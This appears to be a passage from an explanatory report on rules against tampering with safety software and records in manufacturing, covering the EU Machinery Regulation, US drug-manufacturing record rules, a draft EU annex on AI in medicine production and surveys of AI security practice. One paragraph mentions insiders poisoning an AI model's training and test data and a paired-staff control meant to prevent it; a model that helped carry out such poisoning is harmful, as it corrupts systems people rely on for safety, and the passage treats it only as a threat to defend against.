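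The EU's Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, and its rule on protection against corruption requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate changes. Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* explains that a new machine must identify the software it needs to run safely and record every intervention in that software, including authorised ones. Such a record could expose a technician who misuses legitimate access, which a rule about outsiders would miss. But the rule protects people near the machine, not the quality of what it makes. It also covers only machines that reach the market from that date, and factories often keep machines for decades.

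The Omnibus also removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of Article 15. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. How much protection these requirements give will depend on their wording, which the Commission has yet to adopt.

Drug manufacturers have had stricter duties for much longer. In the United States, the rules for electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, require a secure, time-stamped log of every entry, change and deletion, and a change must not hide the earlier value. The manufacturing rules in 21 CFR Part 211 require a second person to review laboratory records and a separate quality unit to approve or reject each batch. The manufacturer must also keep reserve samples from every batch, usually enough to repeat the required tests twice. An inspector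 can test these samples to check whether the original result was true, which the log can't establish because it shows only whether somebody changed the result.

The European Commission published a draft annex on AI in medicine manufacturing, Annex 22, in July 2025. Under the draft, employees who had seen a model's test data could help train that model only if they worked in a pair with someone who had not. This would make it harder for one person to poison the training data and the test data in the same way.

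### How many companies apply these controls

The available figures are only indirect. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The sample was small, and the interviews predate the 2025 guidance. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64% of organisations reported having a process to assess the security of AI tools before using them, up from 37% a year earlier.

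That is a large improvement, but a company can answer yes just by sending its suppliers a questionnaire. Neither survey measured how many manufacturers sign their training labels or send known-defective parts through inspection. Because the NSA and CISA guidance is voluntary, companies don't have to report whether they follow it. A customer who wants to know has to ask the supplier, preferably for its latest reference test results and the name of whoever measured the parts.
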